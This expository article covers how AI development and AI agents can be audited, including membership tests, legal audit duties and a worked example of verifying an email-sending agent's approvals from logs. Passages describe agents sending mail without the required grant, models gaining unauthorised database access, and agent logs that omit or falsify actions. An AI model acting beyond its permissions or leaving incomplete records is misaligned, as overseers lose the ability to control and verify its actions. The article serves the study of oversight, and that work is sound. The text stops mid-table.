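# Auditability of AI development and of models built with shared toolkits

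## What auditability means and what is being audited

A system, or the process behind it, is auditable if an independent person can check claims about it. Auditing is most familiar from accounting, where an auditor compares a company's financial statements with invoices, contracts and bank records. In artificial intelligence, the claim is usually about a model, a program that learns its behaviour from data, and the evidence consists largely of records the developer kept while making the model.

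In March 2026 Cursor, which sells a coding tool, released a model called Composer 2. A customer might reasonably have asked which data and earlier models went into it, and who at Cursor approved the release. Cursor had not disclosed that it started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model. Lee Robinson of Cursor then said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Outsiders could identify the base model with some luck, but they cannot determine that fraction from the finished product. An auditor would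 need Cursor's computing records to check it.

### Why the finished model is not enough

Questions about training data have the same problem. A finished model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The model should therefore predict text from its training set slightly better than comparable text it wasn't trained on, and researchers have built "membership tests" that use this difference.

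*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) compared two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, to test whether the family whose training text contained more copies of a sentence predicted it more easily. Both families' makers had published their training text, so an index could count the copies of any sentence in each collection. The study ran the same 747 sentences from six novels through a model of each family. More copies made a sentence slightly easier to predict, but exposure accounted for under one percent of the variation. The signal was strong only above roughly a thousand copies. Sentences that common are famous lines that appear frequently in both collections, so the test could not separate the effect of exposure from that of fame.

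Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the test under much better conditions in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran one stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 closely matched pairs. They compared the result with AI2's own run, which was identical except for the insertions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the basic test detected 3.8% of the documents inserted once. A refined statistic with a separate threshold for each kind of source raised that to 31.4%. Collections are easier to detect than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting that training had used the collection. A publisher with a large archive is thus better placed than a single author, provided it also has similar documents that the developer certainly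 did not use and a reference model close to the original. An outsider can train such a reference model only if the developer has published the training recipe.

Better statistics will not remove the whole problem, because two datasets with nothing in common can lead to the same weights, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Each training step averages over a small batch of examples, and a different batch can produce almost the same step. A developer could therefore swap batches in the training log and deny having used the originals. Thudi and colleagues concluded that a developer that claims to have removed someone's data from a model can offer for audit only the claim that it ran a particular procedure. The weights also contain no record of who approved the release.

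### Audit, auditability and their neighbours

An audit is an independent, evidence-based check of a claim or practice against criteria fixed beforehand in a named version of a policy, standard or rule. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit similarly and treats auditability as the capacity of a system, including the processes of building and maintaining it, to undergo one. A system can therefore be auditable without ever being audited. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds a consequence for AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email and databases. If a rule requires a user's approval before some action and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot determine whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)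 likewise calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did.

Transparency means that information about a system is available. It helps an audit, but a developer can publish a great deal and still omit the one record needed to check a claim. An audit also does not require publication. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes how auditors in other industries see restricted information and then vouch for the claims or release a summary.

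Explainability concerns whether people can understand how a system reaches its results. It differs from auditability, and a system can have either property without the other. Between 2012 and 2023 DUO, the Dutch agency responsible for student grants, used a simple rule to profile students when verifying their grants. The rule looked at type of education, age and distance from the parents' home, so anyone could explain a given result in a sentence. But no one could tell from the rule alone whether it discriminated, because it did not include migration background. Outsiders could not audit the rule until DUO gave them data and documents. External auditors then established that it had disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background. The minister apologised in 2024, and a compensation plan of 61 million euros followed for more than 10,000 students. Verma and colleagues count the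 case as auditability done well, which is fair, since DUO had the evidence and gave auditors access to it.

OLMo 2 1B is the reverse case. Nobody can fully explain why a model with a billion weights prefers one word to another, but an outsider can check what data the training stage used. AI2 released the data, the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights during training) and the random seed that fixes the order of the data. Banaei and colleagues, a team at KTH in Stockholm, used these to rebuild the sequence and rerun the stage with their insertions.

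Testing measures how a model behaves on chosen inputs, and it can miss how the model was made. Robinson said that Composer 2's benchmark results differ from those of Kimi K2.5 because of further training, so the scores would probably not have revealed that Kimi K2.5 was the base model. Calling a test result a pass also requires a criterion. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates for the US justice system how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had put Black defendants in the medium or high risk groups more than twice as often as white defendants. The developers replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, point out that a system cannot in practice satisfy both definitions of fairness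 at once. Verma and colleagues attribute the long public dispute to the program's secrecy. Publishing the formula would have answered other questions, but it probably would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides had not agreed on a definition of fairness to test against. Criteria therefore need to be fixed first, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) makes this a condition of calling a claim auditable.

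Cobbe and colleagues prefer the word "reviewability", which they take from English administrative law. A court reviewing a public decision generally asks whether the official considered the relevant facts, ignored the irrelevant ones and did not hand the decision to someone else, rather than whether the outcome was right. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, and judges can review decisions without them. Applied to a model, this approach focuses on the people who chose the data, set the target and approved the release, rather than on the model's inner workings. The information they record should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever will review it. Verma and colleagues include reviewability in auditability, and this broader sense is more useful here because inspecting a model cannot answer questions about its approval.

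### How a model is made, and what each stage could leave behind

Even a small model such as OLMo 2 1B can take many steps to build. AI2 first trained it on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on another 50 billion in a "mid-training" stage of 23,852 updates. Next came fine-tuning, which is further training that shapes a general model for use. AI2 trained the model to imitate example answers, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and ran two rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could verify. The version AI2 released is the checkpoint from step 2,000 of the last round, saved before that round ended. AI2 also ran mid-training with three different seeds. The released model is therefore one of many files the project produced, and a claim about it needs a record linking that file to a particular training run.

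Most developers do not make everything themselves. A shared toolkit is software, a base model or a service that many developers use to build their own models. They can use one at any stage of development.

| Stage | What the developer does | What may come from a shared source | Records the stage could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathers, filters and labels data | Public datasets, filtering software | Origin and licence of each dataset; filters, and the reasons for them |
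| Training | Adjusts the weights in one or more training runs | Training libraries, a base model | Code version, settings, seed, data order, checkpoints, abandoned attempts |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further for its intended use | Example sets, hosted training services | Starting and final checkpoints; who chose the examples and rewards |
| Evaluation | Tests a checkpoint for ability, safety and bias | Benchmarks, test kits | Exact checkpoint and test version; all results, including poor ones |
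| Release | Decides who may use the model and how | Hosting services | Who approved it, on what evidence and with what conditions |
| Later changes | Retrains, adds filters, updates software | New versions of any component | What changed, when, on whose authority, and which tests someone repeated |

Composer 2 used at least two shared sources, its base model and the hosted platform of a company called Fireworks. Cursor used the platform for reinforcement learning and for running the model, according to a statement from Moonshot's Kimi team that Willison (2026) reproduced. An auditor with complete records of Cursor's own work would still have questions for both suppliers. For each library, toolkit or test kit that a developer brings in, Cobbe and colleagues suggest recording the version, maker, documentation, licence and limits on use.

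Training software can write some of these records automatically as it runs, but people have to remember to record their own decisions. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where staff never think to write a decision down, even though they aren't trying to conceal it. They also insist on records of what people actually did, since written procedures tend to differ from daily practice. But storing everything is also a mistake, because it is expensive, puts private data at risk and can overwhelm the reviewer.

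### Who audits, and what they audit

An organisation's own audit team carries out an internal audit. The team can see code and data early, while faults are still easy to correct. It is independent only to the extent that it is separate from the people whose work it checks, and Verma and colleagues note that outsiders seldom see the results and do not find them credible. An external audit brings in a third party, such as a specialist firm, a research group or the official body that the EU's AI Act requires for certain high-risk systems. External audits are more credible but often happen later, when harm may already have spread. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that third parties who work only from public products and documents lack the detail to judge most safety claims, and that developers who grant more access can influence an assessment's timing, scope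 and publication.

Audits also differ in what they examine. An audit of a model examines its outputs, sometimes without the developer's permission. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in Gender Shades, which tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found that IBM's was wrong for about 35% of dark-skinned women and 1% of light-skinned men. An audit of an organisation examines how it makes decisions, protects its files and responds to warnings, and the auditor needs its cooperation. Brundage and colleagues argue that people are easily misled when they read a verdict on one component as a verdict on the whole. For example, tests of a developer's public products would not cover a powerful model that it runs only internally, or show that it guards the weights badly. But an audit of the organisation can find every procedure in order even though the model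 works badly, so DUO's auditors needed the data as well as the documents.

### How auditing changes the organisation

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* gives reasons to doubt that records would look the same if nobody were going to check them, as auditing assumes. Power studied the spread of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when it moved from company accounts into medicine, teaching and environmental protection. Much of that work had never produced anything an auditor could inspect, so organisations introduced numerical measures of performance, which then altered the work. The LSE, where Power teaches, describes auditing in his account as "a force for unintended change". A later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that keeping an audit trail shapes the habits of the people who keep it, which helps to explain why auditing keeps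 growing despite its critics.

Suppose an AI developer must hold a safety review before each release, and its auditors verify this by counting completed forms. The forms do not show whether the reviewer had time to read the test results or could have delayed the launch. A team short of time will prioritize the forms over the review itself, so the reviews get worse while the records get tidier, even if no one lies. Brundage and colleagues similarly fear that auditing of leading AI companies could become a "checkbox exercise".

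Anonymous former customers of Delve, a startup that sells help with security compliance, recently alleged that it fabricated audit reports, which goes further than anything Power describes. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, they said that 493 of the 494 reports they examined were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. Delve denies the allegations. It had helped to certify LiteLLM, an AI software project that malware later hit, though *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) rightly observes that no certificate keeps malware out. If the allegations are true, the reports were forged, and comparing them with one another was enough to raise suspicion. The slow drift that Power describes is harder to detect because each record is genuine. An auditor has to check more than the form of the records, for instance by asking whether any review ever changed a release.

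### Hashes and digital signatures

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered a record since its author wrote it, and that the model under examination is the one customers use. A hash, which is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file of any size, helps with both. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and with a modern method nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the developer records the hash of the weights in the release approval, an auditor can later compute the hash of the file in use and compare the two.

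A digital signature adds the identity of the signer, who holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The signer's software combines the secret key with the file's hash to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. Developers can also chain their records by putting the hash of each entry into the next, so a change to an old entry breaks every later link. Nian and colleagues rank a chained log above one that only forbids deletion. They rank a signed log above both because a third party can verify it without relying on the system that produced it.

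These methods protect integrity, meaning that entries remain as they were written. They do not ensure completeness, meaning that every event that should have an entry has one. An operator who controls both the log and the key can remove an awkward entry and sign the shortened log again. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes using this manipulation, among others, to test auditors' methods. A signature also proves only who made a statement, not that the statement is true.

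## Why organisations seek audits, with and without a legal duty

Keeping good records costs a developer money, and having someone else check them adds to the cost. At the end of 2026, few laws in force require an AI developer to let in an outside auditor, but some organisations arrange audits anyway. Their reasons differ in who benefits, who pays and how well the arrangement has worked in AI so far.

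### Reasons that need no law

A developer may seek an audit to find its own mistakes. It pays for the audit, but the people whom a faulty model would have harmed also benefit. The best evidence that audits lead to repairs comes from one the developers had not requested. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the IBM, Microsoft and Face++ products that Gender Shades had covered. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for dark-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of those women. The companies in the first audit could evidently fix the fault once someone had pointed it out, but this was not a controlled comparison, and bad press may have done as much as the measurements to prompt the repairs.

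There is less evidence about internal checks. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn the EU AI Act's rules into a list of questions about a system that reads CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist. The bank evidently thought the exercise was worth its staff's time. The team tried the list on a simplified example and left measuring its value to later work, so nobody yet knows how many faults it would catch.

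Records also help a developer to reconstruct an incident. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's database. Investigators need to know which version of the model ran, what instructions and permissions it had, and who granted them. If only the agent's conversation survives, they may be unable to tell whether the model was badly trained or someone carelessly gave it access. The developer pays to store records before it knows whether it will need them, while much of the benefit goes to the victim and to other developers whose systems have the same weakness. Developers will therefore probably keep too few records unless they are required to keep more.

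*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and attributes the attack to OpenAI. These cases show why a developer would want an audit trail, but they are not evidence that audits have made incidents easier to explain.

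Companies buy security certificates because their customers ask for them, so buyers already pay for assurance, at least indirectly. But a seller who needs a certificate to close a deal has little reason to pay for a thorough audit, a weakness in this market that the allegations against Delve point to. A buyer with legal duties of its own should be more demanding. Under the AI Act, a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model is responsible for the whole tool, so it has a strong motive to ask the model's maker for evidence. It often has little power to insist, however, and Punzi and colleagues find that it may struggle to get the technical information it needs, especially when the model is proprietary.

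An insurer can lose money if an audit is poor. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US startup, combines insurance for AI agents with certification against its own standard, AIUC-1. The developer pays for both and can show the cover to customers. The arrangement is new, and only a record of claims could show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

California's new law, SB 813, adds a related incentive. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court there may treat an audit done to one of the standards identified under the law as relevant but not conclusive evidence (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). A developer who commissions an audit may therefore have a better defence if sued, and so may its insurer.

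Investors are the traditional audience for financial audits. The audited company pays an accounting firm, and shareholders rely on the result. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, wants AI auditing to work the same way, and points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the books of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. The threat to an auditor's reputation is real, but it didn't stop Andersen from approving those books. The evidence that investors drive AI safety audits is weaker than the evidence for buyers or insurers, and the new laws were not designed for investors. The Illinois statute, for example, does not count a fall in share value as damage.

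Finally, a careful developer may seek an audit because it wants people to believe a safety claim that they cannot check themselves. Without an audit, they have trouble telling the developer apart from a careless competitor that makes the same claim. The audit benefits both the careful developer and the public, and the developer usually pays for it. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), outside assessment could also reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that an internal review lacks.

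### The commitment of December 2026

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors although no law requires them to. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met with the companies.

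Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the steps AI companies are to take. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

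Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. The list of deadlines also doesn't specify what the auditors may see, what they will judge it against, or whether anyone outside the company will read their findings. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards for its controls, so an auditor who starts work immediately may have no criteria to apply.

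The commitment also leaves the companies' motives unclear. They made it to a government that can regulate them and buy from them. They may want the public to believe their safety claims, or they may want to stay on good terms with Washington and discourage stricter rules. The audits will be better evidence of their motives, particularly if a company publishes an unflattering one.

### What the law requires

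The main legal measures mostly start later, and several of them place no duty on developers at all.

| Measure | Who has to act | What they have to do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Providers of the systems | Keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in products with their own EU safety rules | Providers of the systems | The same | From 2 August 2028 |
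| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most powerful models | Hire an independent auditor every year | From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Set criteria for designating expert auditors | By 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Register before selling or conducting a covered audit | From 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission | Study whether a framework for such auditors is feasible | No duty on developers |

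The EU first planned to apply its high-risk rules from August 2026 and August 2027, then postponed them. Articles 11 and 12 matter most for auditability. Article 11 requires a provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and keep that documentation up to date. The documentation must cover how the provider developed the system, including any pre-trained models or tools from third parties and how the provider used or changed them. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically while it operates. Those logs could help to reconstruct a bad hiring decision, but they would not show how the developer trained the model.

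For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance with these duties, and authorities can ask for the documents later. The Act therefore makes many systems easier to audit without requiring an independent audit of each one.

Illinois, by contrast, became the first state to require yearly independent audits of such developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the law with earlier ones that relied on developers' self-reporting, such as California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks.

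The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The operations include later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as certain events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

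The auditor then checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on the framework and related reports. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor's report must explain any material departure from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the methods and information behind the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

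The Act has two weaknesses for auditing. First, it gives auditors access to records but does not list which training records a developer must create, so the records an auditor needs may not exist. Second, the developer writes its own framework, and the Act prescribes the topics but leaves most of the substance open. Because the Act penalises a company that breaks its own framework, a cautious lawyer might promise less in it.

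The penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A critical audit report may worry a developer more than the fine, provided the redactions leave enough for readers to understand the criticism.

California has so far regulated AI auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff and independence, among other things. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls this a first-in-the-nation framework, but the statute expressly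 does not require developers to undergo an audit. AB 1405 adds a public registry of auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must give clients a signed report, and the public can report auditors' misconduct to the agency.

The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a state commission only to evaluate whether a framework for licensed auditors would be feasible and what effects it would have. The study it requires must also cover existing methods, practice in other states and the cost to government. The Transparency Coalition overstates this mandate when it writes that HB 797 directs the commission to recommend legislation to license auditors.

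### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's audit requirement has been in force longer than any of these measures. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias by race and sex each year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

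For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

Those counts do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether theirs does. An employer with no report on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a condition Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

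The published results have a similar problem. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. In the US, a ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a warning sign. Nearly all the reports the students found showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with lower ratios may also have concluded that they had no duty to publish.

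The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) later reviewed the city's performance in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints, but three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line did not reach the right place. The legal duty alone was not enough, because outsiders could not tell which companies it covered and the department did not look hard for violations.

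Illinois has avoided part of this problem. Its thresholds are numbers, which leave less room for interpretation than "substantially assists". From 1 January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish the names of those that have filed. Anyone will then be able to see if a well-known company is missing. Outsiders still cannot measure how much computing a secret training run used, so the state will need to ask for evidence from companies that say they fall below the thresholds.

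### The case against wider auditing

Critics worry about the cost to small developers. A developer has to assemble records, answer questions and pay the auditor even if its product sells poorly, so a general duty could favour the largest companies. Illinois avoids this problem by setting a revenue threshold for its audits, and SB 813 requires California's agency to accept, where practicable, reports that auditors have already prepared for similar rules. The objection has more force in the EU, where the high-risk rules depend on what a system does rather than on who sells it. The AI Act lets small firms use simplified documentation, but this doesn't help a startup whose supplier refuses to explain how it trained the underlying model.

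A more serious worry is that a favourable report might persuade people to trust a system that nobody knows how to assess. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it is still very difficult to build tests that measure what the assessor wants to measure, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing.

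Many useful claims are narrower than "this model is safe". An auditor can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised on the version it released, and whether anyone acted on the results. This requires good records but no settled science of risk. SB 813 directs the state to convene working groups on standards and to say publicly that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. These are sensible precautions, though a customer who sees the word "audited" may never read the disclaimer. Auditors can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by putting the exact claim they checked next to their verdict.

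Developers also object that an audit exposes trade secrets, security arrangements and dangerous test results. Illinois lets them restrict copying and even note-taking, and require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises. They can redact the published report if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and the state's freedom of information law exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers held by officials. But an auditor who cannot take notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the developer disputes, and a second auditor will find it hard to check the first one's work.

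## Stating a claim so that records can settle it

An auditor can't check the claim "our model is safe" because it doesn't specify which harms it covers, which version of the model it refers to, or what result would show it to be false. "A person approves every release" sounds more precise but has similar gaps. A "release" may or may not include a model for internal use, and an approval could be a signed review of test results or a thumbs-up in a chat channel. If the auditor settles these questions only after reading the records, the developer can argue for whichever interpretation its records satisfy.

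### What a claim has to specify

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* defines an auditable claim as one that specifies four things before anyone gives a verdict:

- the policy, and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

The definition was written for agents, but it also works for development. The claim "a person approves every release" might become "the safety lead approved every set of weights that the company offered to customers between January and June 2026, before release, as version 4 of the release policy requires". The auditor would compare the hosting service's list of released files with the approvals. "Our model is safe" can't be restated this way, but a developer can replace it with narrower claims, for example that the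 released weights scored below the policy's limit on each test for help with biological weapons.

The paper allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action in scope broke the policy. It is supported if each action in scope complied and there is evidence that the records capture all of them. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

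Suppose a developer made 40 releases and claims that each was approved. One release without approval contradicts the claim, even if the records of the other 39 have disappeared. To confirm the claim, an auditor needs evidence that all 40 releases were approved and that there were no others. An approval missing from the log counts as a violation only if the log is complete, since otherwise the developer may have obtained the approval and lost the record.

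A developer that loses incriminating records can therefore turn "contradicted" into "undecidable". Customers should not read "undecidable" as a mild form of "supported".

### What this takes from accounting

Auditors outside AI already work this way. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for audits of matters other than past financial accounts, allows an auditor to accept work only if, among other conditions, the criteria are suitable and the auditor expects to obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Reliable" means that different auditors would measure the same thing reasonably consistently, which they could not do if the criterion were simply "safe". If the conditions are not met and cannot be, the auditor must decline the work unless the law requires it.

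The standard also lets an auditor examine only the part of a subject for which suitable criteria exist, though the report may need to make that limit clear. Criteria designed for a single engagement are unsuitable under the standard if they lead to a misleading report. This safeguard is useful here because a developer could otherwise narrow its claim to leave out anything awkward.

Accounting also separates occurrence from completeness. In ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021), Singapore's version of the international standard ISA 315, occurrence means that recorded events happened. To test occurrence, auditors start from an entry in the books and look for the event behind it. To test completeness, they start from outside evidence, such as a customer's confirmation, and look for the entry, because starting only from the entries would never reveal a missing one.

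Outside evidence does not always exist. ISCA gives the example of a phone company. Its auditor cannot observe past calls, and so typically tests the controls that capture calls and pass them to the billing system. Auditors of many AI agents are in a similar position, because only the agent's own software records what it did.

### An agent that sends emails

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies the method to a hypothetical example. A firm's agent reads and summarises the documents in one folder and sends emails. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Under its more exact policy, P-7 version 3, the agent may send an email with an attachment outside the firm only if a signed-in person has already approved a "grant" that covers it. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The auditable claim is that every such email the agent sent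 in March 2026 met this policy.

The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records the deliveries. Every external email must pass through the gateway. The claim does not cover emails without attachments, but the agent could paste a confidential document into the body of one, so a "supported" verdict would not show that the firm's original sentence is true.

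An auditor who has only the agent's configuration cannot settle the claim. The configuration includes an approval step and lets the agent write to any outside address, but it doesn't record what the agent sent in March.

With all three logs, the auditor can check individual emails. On 4 March the server recorded a user's approval of a grant, and four seconds later the gateway delivered an email with the same recipient and attachment hash as in the approval record. This email met the policy. The claim holds only if every other delivery in March has a match like this.

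On 6 March the agent sent an attachment to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation from the chat interface under the user's account, but neither the agent's log nor the server's contains a grant. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, this email alone contradicts the claim for the whole month. The confirmation does not change this, because P-7 requires a grant and the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation.

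Another email also has no grant in the surviving records, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The grant may have existed, so the verdict is undecidable. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

In the last situation, the gateway lists four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log lists three. The log's signatures and hash chain are valid. The log may have dropped an entry, the agent may have sent the email by a route it does not log, or a person may have used the same account. An auditor cannot tell from these records who sent the fourth email, but the gateway could have identified the sender by recording which program sent each message.

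### Three conditions for agents

The paper draws three conditions from this case and proves that, under its assumptions, no audit can support a claim without them. It assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may omit actions but never invents them. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter those records. The paper calls a decision rule "sound" if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

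The proofs all use the same argument. Suppose two histories of March would leave the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other. The rule's only input is the records, so it must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

Records can support the claim only if any email the agent sends without a grant would leave a trace in an independent record. Otherwise, take a history in which the claim is true and add an untraced email, sent without a grant, that the agent omits from its own log. The records are the same but the claim is now false, so no sound rule can support it. The gateway meets this requirement only if the agent has no other way to send email.

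Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearsay* that few agents meet this condition by default. In all sixteen agent frameworks they examined, only the harness, the software that calls tools on the model's behalf, wrote the record. In 19 of 28 runs, the widely used harness SWE-agent saved a record that lacked tool calls the model had made, although nobody had tampered with the harness. Dai and colleagues then kept a second record outside the harness and compared the two. Under rules fixed beforehand, this comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Readers given only the harness's record did much worse. In a separate set of 115 altered records, a majority of the human readers noticed the alteration in 37% of cases.

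No sound rule can support the claim that a person authorised a particular action if only the agent's interface records approvals, or if the server records that a person approved an email but not who would receive it. The records could be the same if the person had approved nothing, or had approved a different recipient. Accountants address a similar problem by having different people authorise a payment and record it. In AI development, an approval that doesn't include the checkpoint's hash has the same weakness as an email approval that omits the recipient, since a team could obtain it for Tuesday's checkpoint and release Friday's.

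Under P-7, one grant can list several documents for one recipient, and the auditor can still check each email against it. A person therefore doesn't have to approve every email separately. Separate approvals could encourage people to click without reading.

A log's completeness needs to be checked separately from its integrity, because a hash chain covers only what was logged. If an agent sends an email and never logs it, the chain still checks out. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness called aider falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. The hash chain checked out in all 28 runs.

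That experiment also shows that it is generous to assume an audited party never invents anything. The impossibility results still hold without this assumption, because more freedom to lie only adds histories that fit the records. A contradiction that relies on the agent's own log becomes less certain, though a firm has little reason to invent evidence against itself. The assumption that the writers are independent matters more. In the example, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the server, so a customer who distrusts the whole firm would want at least one record from outside it.

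The proofs also demand more certainty than auditors normally do. A sound rule never gives a wrong conclusion, while IAASB asks auditors only to reduce the risk of one to an acceptable level and accepts that evidence is usually persuasive rather than conclusive. An auditor who has tested the logging controls and a sample of emails may reasonably report support in that weaker sense, but should say how they could have missed an unrecorded email.

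### A claim about training data

The same method works for a claim about how a developer made a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a model that has trained on them may score well without being any better at new ones. Suppose a developer claims that "no item of benchmark B was in the fine-tuning data of model M, version 2". A worksheet for this invented model could look like this:

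| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
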